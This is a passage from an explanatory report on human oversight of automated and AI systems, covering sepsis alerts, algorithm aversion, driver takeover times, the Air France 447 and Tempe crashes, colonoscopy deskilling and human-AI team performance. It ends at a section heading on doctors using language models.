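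Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

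| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the lowest false-alarm rate, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The 60 per cent figure also overstates the model's performance, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, for whom the model is unreliable. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so the model would have given usable warning in only about 42 per cent of cases.

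One patient can set off many alerts, so the load on staff is heavier than the table suggests. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within the next 12 hours.

A newer evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), covers 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The model caught 62 per cent of sepsis cases. It gave 6 false alerts for every true one when each stay was counted once, and 24 when each prediction was counted separately, which is closer to what a doctor would experience.

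Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the alert load. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the model's ability to predict which patients would develop sepsis fell almost to the level of chance. This is probably because a false alert in the morning can silence a true one in the afternoon.

Neither evaluation measured how clinicians responded, and the Boston hospitals did not show clinicians the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the earlier model's alerts in 2023. That is close to the share of alerts that were right in the evaluation of 38,455 stays, as matching would predict, but the two figures may come from different hospitals. An acknowledgement is also only a click, and a doctor may examine a patient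 without clicking.

Sepsis alerts can still help if somebody acts on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which the alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The trial does not show how much of the reduction came from the model and how much from involving the pharmacist.

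### Abandoning a better forecaster

People may reject a risk score or forecast even when it is right. Because it accompanies every case, they can't have learned to ignore it simply from being interrupted too often. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw how a statistical model performed, some saw how a human forecaster (usually themselves) performed, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

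The model outperformed people in every study, with human errors 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97 per cent larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Participants who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 per cent of them saw it do better. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human.

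Some loss of confidence was reasonable in the student task. The model missed a student's percentile rank by about 23 points on average, only slightly better than the 25 or so from guessing the 50th percentile for everyone. But participants missed by about 27, so they were wrong to prefer their own predictions. In the airline task, the model was off by about 4 ranks out of 50 and people by about 8, but people abandoned the model there too.

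The same researchers reported a simple way to reduce this aversion in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020). They told 288 people that a model's forecasts of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it.

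The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later study, 47 per cent of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model. In another study, people who could overrule half the forecasts by any amount chose the model just as readily, but did no better than people who could not change it.

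### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments that found the opposite preference. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Participants estimated quantities from images and forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on the advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

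The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in its forecasts than in the human's. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors, especially if they could do the task themselves. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's larger.

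Whether people accept a machine's help also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin and colleagues, combines more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the task did not need personal treatment. They welcomed it for sales forecasts but resisted it for diagnosing skin cancer, although it does that at least as well as people. A bank clerk may see a loan application as routine while the applicant sees it as personal, so they may disagree about using the same model.

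Aversion to AI may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combines 440 results from about 76,000 people, finds a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. These are averages over consumers, many of whom only gave an opinion, so they are weak evidence of how a nurse responds to an alarm after hearing 300 that day.

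### Calibrated trust

John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people's trust in automation should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. Managers may instead want to increase trust when they see staff ignoring a good model, or reduce it when they see staff following a bad one. Lee and See added that trust should change when the machine's capability changes, and should apply to particular functions and situations instead of the whole system. A loan clerk might rely on the model for salaried customers but check its scores for people who have just arrived in the country.

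An invented example shows why the average level of trust is not enough. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right.

| What the clerk does | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of advice, chosen at random | 90 | 90 |
| Follows 98% after a talk praising the model | 18 | 98 |
| Follows 70% after a talk on its failures | 270 | 70 |
| Learns to follow 98% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 18 | 40 |

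The first clerk has no idea which advice to reject, but looks perfectly calibrated because the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the clerk follows it 90 per cent of the time. Each talk reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Which talk does more good depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Only the last clerk makes fewer errors of both kinds, which requires some information about the individual case.

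Like the talk praising the model, letting people adjust a forecast by two percentiles made them more willing to use a good model, but it would probably do the same for a bad one. The data check in Manzey and colleagues' experiment did help people tell true alarms from false ones, but it took only eight seconds and always gave the right answer. A doctor who wants to check a sepsis alert may have to examine the patient, order a blood test and wait, and may still be unsure when the result arrives.

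## Can a person take over in time when the automation fails?

A nurse who doubts an alarm can walk to the bed and look at the patient, but a driver or pilot whose automation stops working may have only seconds to take over, and may not have touched the controls for an hour. Some takeovers fail because the operator runs out of time. Others fail even with enough time, because the operator doesn't understand the situation or has lost the skill to deal with it.

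### The seconds a takeover costs

To take over a car, a driver has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response, get hands and feet back to the controls, and steer or brake. Suppose these steps take five seconds altogether. A car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) covers 150 metres in that time, and it still has to stop. The total distance is

*distance* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*),

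where *v* is the speed, *t* is the takeover time and *a* is the braking. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, stopping from this speed takes another 64 metres.

The table shows what happens if a lorry is standing 150 metres ahead when the warning sounds.

| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 81 m | Stops about 5 m short of the lorry |
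| 3 seconds | 90 m | Hits it at 28 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | Hits it at 79 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | Hits it at 108 km/h |

The 2.7 seconds in the first row is the average across 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, ranging from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. People responded quickly when they had to, and in one experiment they braked an average of 0.87 seconds after seeing a conspicuous red stop sign. The 19.8-second mean came from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no reason to hurry. Measured takeover times therefore reflect how fast people choose to respond as well as how fast they can.

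Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, enough to turn the near miss in the table into a crash at about 80 kilometres an hour. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Averages that include repeated trials may therefore understate how long drivers need on a real road, where a failure may be their first in months. In the few studies that compared types of warning, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual warning.

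Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the mean takeover time, and that collisions come from these outliers. At a mean of 2.7 seconds, many drivers in the lorry example would crash. Almost all of the 129 studies used simulators, and only 5 used a real car.

A fast takeover can still be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, more weaving and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of this, but a shorter warning can also make drivers respond faster and make a crash more likely.

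Designers can give drivers more time by warning them earlier. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, including one that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. At 30 metres a second, a 10-second warning requires the car to detect 300 metres in advance that it will need help. It can do this for the end of a mapped motorway, but not for an obstacle that its sensors fail to recognise.

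### What people lose while they only watch

Someone who has not been doing a task takes longer to understand the situation. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. People who have only been monitoring perform worse when they take over, partly because their situation awareness has declined. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

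Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated navigation task. Some participants chose routes alone. Others used an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Depending on the group, the program advised them, acted with their consent, acted unless they vetoed its choice, or decided everything. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide unaided.

In one study, people who had worked with automation took longer to decide after it failed, and the delay was associated with lower situation awareness. Those under full automation had seen the same information as the others and could report it about as well, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving its solution. If so, telling operators to watch the screen more closely will not prevent these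 effects.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later part of the task, such as deciding instead of analysing, or more of the same part. For each experiment, they calculated how closely the systems' ranking by automation matched their ranking by performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

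More automation was associated with better routine performance (average rank correlation +0.51), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to work by hand (−0.34), and with lower situation awareness (−0.29). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Because the analysis used rankings, it shows the direction of these effects but not their size in seconds or errors.

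Performance after a breakdown seemed to drop most where automation began to select the action instead of only analysing the information. In experiments that crossed this boundary, automation's correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. At the loan desk, the boundary lies between showing a risk score and showing "recommend decline". One plausible explanation is that people remember and understand a choice better when they make it themselves. But the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, since few of those that crossed the boundary also measured a complete return to manual work.

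Of the 11 experiments with data on situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Endsley and David Kaber reported one of those two in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students who had just learned the task.

### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

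Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three levels of computer support. With more automation, their situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from students doing laboratory tasks may not carry over to a power plant at all.

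Several of the researchers behind the 2014 analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation in this experiment never failed. The computer guided operators through tests of the plant's pressure-relief system, and the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. A working assistant may well help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself gives wrong guidance or stops.

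They also object to the measure of situation awareness, which was based on operators' answers about how important various readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference. In ratings of their own experience, the operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

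The objection about the valve is the most serious, because it means the experiment tested how operators handle a broken valve rather than a broken procedure system. That is still useful to know, since plant operators presumably face broken valves more often. Wickens and colleagues accept that experiments with professionals are scarce and that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in complex workplaces. Two well-documented accidents give some idea of what can go wrong there, although accidents can't show how often takeovers succeed.

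### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its reconstruction in 2012.

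| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The co-pilot at the controls takes over and soon pulls the nose up; the aircraft climbs |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 | A stall warning begins to sound continuously; the co-pilot adds power but keeps pulling up |
| About 60 | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and then begins to fall |
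| 97 | The captain returns; at about this time the stall warning stops |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the ocean, killing all 228 people on board |

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft was flyable when the autopilot disconnected, and the crew could have kept it level with a known combination of pitch and power until the airspeed readings returned about a minute later. By then the aircraft was already stalling. The co-pilots had over four minutes before impact, but less than one minute to prevent the stall.

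The crew noticed the failure at once and took the controls within seconds, so a study that measured only takeover time would count this as a success. But they did not understand the situation. The BEA concluded that they never recognised the stall.

The aircraft's systems made this harder. When the speed readings failed, the flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A worse flaw was that the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the software treated readings of the wing's angle as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The BEA also found that the guidance bars on the pilots' displays kept disappearing and reappearing, and may have encouraged the co-pilot to pull up.

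Neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The autopilot normally flies the aircraft at that height, so they had little chance to learn this on the job.

### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct its behaviour.

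| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches its classification between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It determines that a collision is imminent, but waits for one second before acting |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
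| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

Every time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had built in the one-second wait because the software produced many false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. As a result, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, even the fastest group needed an average of 0.7 seconds to take over.

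The alarm was useless as a request to take over, so safety depended on the operator noticing the danger unaided. The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone from about 6 seconds until 1 second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour and was about 110 metres away when the radar detected Herzberg. A driver with a takeover time of 2.7 seconds could have stopped it in about 80 metres, though a person might not have seen her in the dark as early as the radar did.

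The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for inadequate supervision and for doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors later charged the operator. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

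### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

An obvious remedy is to make sure drivers watch the road. In a 2018 study, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested how far this helps on a test track. Drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for about 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not react to.

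The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to intervene, and reminders from the car kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues attribute these collisions to drivers assuming that the car would deal with the object, and realising that it wouldn't only when it was too late to brake.

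A test track may feel safer than a road, and some drivers might have reacted sooner to a real stationary car than to a dummy or a bag. The result is still a problem for manufacturers, because cameras that watch a driver's eyes can detect someone reading a phone but not someone who is looking at an obstacle and waiting for the car to brake. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on where drivers look as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation.

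Recent US investigations concern cars of this kind, which drivers must supervise throughout. In January 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) advanced its investigation of Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system after fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles. It reported that the system was designed not to respond to stationary vehicles first detected when the car was travelling at 62 miles an hour or more. Like Uber's one-second wait, this was meant to avoid false alarms, but it left the driver to notice the obstacle unaided. A driver whose car has been slowing behind moving traffic has little reason to expect that it won't respond to a stationary vehicle.

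In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. It is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. In March 2026 the agency advanced a separate investigation into how the software performs when glare, dust or other conditions reduce visibility. In crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. An open investigation does not establish a defect, and the number of reports does not show how these cars compare with others per mile driven.

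### Do airline pilots forget how to fly?

More warning time helps only if the operator can still do the task. Bainbridge predicted that plant operators would lose skills they no longer practiced because automation had taken over the work, which is called deskilling. Airline pilots are a good group to study for this, since they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot.

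In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. A few minutes of hand-flying on each flight is not enough to fix this.

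Manual skills can fade too. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, with only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and this difference mattered more than whether the pilot was a captain or a first officer. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings, so lack of practice is a likely cause. But the researchers did not assign pilots to long or short routes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

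The two results are compatible. A skill can be good enough for a routine flight and still be measurably less precise, and the 16 pilots in Casner's study were too few to rule out a moderate decline. Air France 447 fits Casner's finding better, since the co-pilots struggled most with working out what was happening. However, their training gap is not evidence of deskilling, because they had never learned the skill they lacked.

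### Polyps and the 2025 colonoscopy study

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI systems that mark suspected growths on the screen raised this rate by about 8 percentage points.

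*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, and the date of each examination then determined whether it was used. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

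Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They found as many advanced adenomas (the kind more likely to become cancer) per examination as before.

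The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera. Those times could have shown whether they were rushing. Zhou also doubts that the statistical adjustment removed all the differences between the two groups of patients.

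Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations done with AI, which is more than without AI in the same months but less than before AI was introduced. If the AI helped about as much as in the trials, something else must have lowered the detection rate in the second period. It could have been the workload, the patients, or a decline in the doctors' own searching that also affected their work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues consider the last explanation possible and conclude that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may overstate its benefit if using the AI has made the same doctors worse without it.

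The fall also varied among doctors and centres. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

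Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to searching less with AI might also search less without it. The difference matters because old habits might return within days of switching the AI off, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order. Following doctors for some weeks after the AI is switched off would help distinguish the two explanations.

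### What later studies found

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only the Polish study as direct evidence that AI reduces clinicians' unaided performance. Other studies of colonoscopy have not confirmed the decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors for three years at one centre where half the examination rooms had AI. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, matched for patients' characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve.

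In this study, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of the patients examined without AI and 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. *Reply to Henry and East* argues that the cancers were too large for AI to have made a difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. That is plausible, but such differences could also affect the reassuring result about skill. The reply also says that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much in length, patients and method to allow definite conclusions.

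A prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied doctors with different levels of experience and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites what appears to be this trial as having found neither improvement nor deskilling.

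A much larger American study found no sign that AI lowers detection while it is available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals that received the AI devices and fell slightly, from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent, at those that did not. The Polish study had no such comparison group. But the American study did not test how the doctors performed once the AI was gone, so it cannot rule out deskilling.

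The evidence for deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore weak, though nobody has ruled it out. Trainees may be at greater risk, because they might never acquire the skill. An editorial published with the American study warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their lack of skill until the AI was taken away. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

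Some lost skills may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can use the newer techniques to deal with many of those complications without opening it. A polyp detector does not yet replace a doctor's ability to find growths, because when a cyberattack or a software fault disables it, the patient already on the table still needs someone who can find them.

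## Do people and machine-learning tools decide better together than apart?

A doctor who has lost no skill can still make a good tool's results worse by rejecting its right answers more often than correcting its wrong ones. Most studies would not detect this because they compare people who have a tool with people who don't, which shows only whether the tool helps the person. To justify using both, the person and the tool must also decide better together than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding aim of human oversight, above taking over when the AI fails and catching its errors.

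### How many errors a reviewer has to correct

Suppose a tool gives an answer and a reviewer accepts or changes it. Then

*joint accuracy* = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*,

where *a* is the tool's accuracy, *k* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer keeps, and *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with right ones.

If a tool is 90 per cent accurate, and a reviewer keeps 95 per cent of its right answers and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 88.5 per cent, which is worse than the tool alone. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 30 errors but changes 45 right answers to wrong ones. If the same reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time without the tool, a study that only compared reviewers' accuracy with and without the tool would report a gain of 8.5 percentage points.

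The reviewer improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × (1 − *k*). In this example, the reviewer must correct more than 45 per cent of the tool's errors. That percentage rises steeply as the tool becomes more accurate.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors to correct to break even, if the reviewer keeps 95% of right answers | The same, if the reviewer keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
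| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% |

With a very good tool, leaving right answers alone therefore matters more than catching wrong ones. However, the formula treats all errors as equally bad. The reviewer in the example is still worth having if the errors they correct are, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as those they introduce.

### What 106 experiments found

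In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) ran the largest test of whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments that yielded 370 comparisons. The researchers combined the comparisons using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

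The pairs of people and tools did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

| Type of comparison | Pair against the better partner (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Deciding: choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating: producing text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 |
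| The AI is better than the person | −0.54 |
| The person is better than the AI | +0.46 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, as it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between decision and creation tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that when people create something with AI, they supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine parts. By contrast, in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

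In one set of experiments that gave people the same kind of help with different tasks, the results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. The person had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust themselves, which would explain why giving them the final say helped with birds and hurt with hotels.

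These averages are a poor guide to any particular loan desk, because the results varied enormously and sampling error accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation. The analysis also leaves out tasks that one partner cannot do alone, and many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, not the time taken or the harm from rare disasters. Choosing the better partner by its measured score may also slightly exaggerate the loss, since some of that partner's lead may be luck.

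The experiments mostly predate language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The update includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduces that loss to 0.20.

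Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include the AI working alone, so fewer than one in ten can show whether the person added anything. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, although a checking agent built on another company's model found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. The age of the models is a more serious limit, because the update accepts only peer-reviewed experiments, and many of those will have used models much weaker than the current ones. Better models give more right answers that a person could wrongly overrule, so the loss could grow unless people also get better at knowing when to intervene.

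### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

A person and a machine-learning tool can fail together even when each has information the other lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the combined judgement of five chest specialists.

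The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent, so they could use information that the AI lacked. A statistical formula that combined their unaided judgements with the AI's predictions did better than the AI alone.

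The lack of an average effect hides gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was unsure. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log(*final odds*) = *b* × log(*AI's evidence*) + *d* × log(*own odds*).

Odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should change those odds. Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own judgment perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The estimated weights for the radiologists were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own judgment.

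Giving the AI's predictions too little weight wastes good advice, but this alone could not have made the radiologists' judgments worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction. The harm came from also treating each prediction as an independent opinion, although it was based on the same image the radiologist had seen.

Suppose, in an invented case, that 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30 per cent. The AI gives the same estimate in response to the same shadow. If the AI has detected nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30 per cent, because going higher would count the shadow twice. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight as an independent opinion would go up to 62 per cent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would go up to about 40 per cent.

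The AI in this experiment dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities. Radiologists saw 50 examples of its output beforehand, but the experiment did not test whether they would use it better with more experience.

Radiologists change how they use AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned how good the AI was, or they may have stopped checking. We cannot tell which from agreement rates, because *k* and *c* in the formula depend on which findings were right. Patient deaths did not change, but the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which is a benefit even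 if radiologists and AI together were no more accurate than the AI alone.

### Doctors with language models

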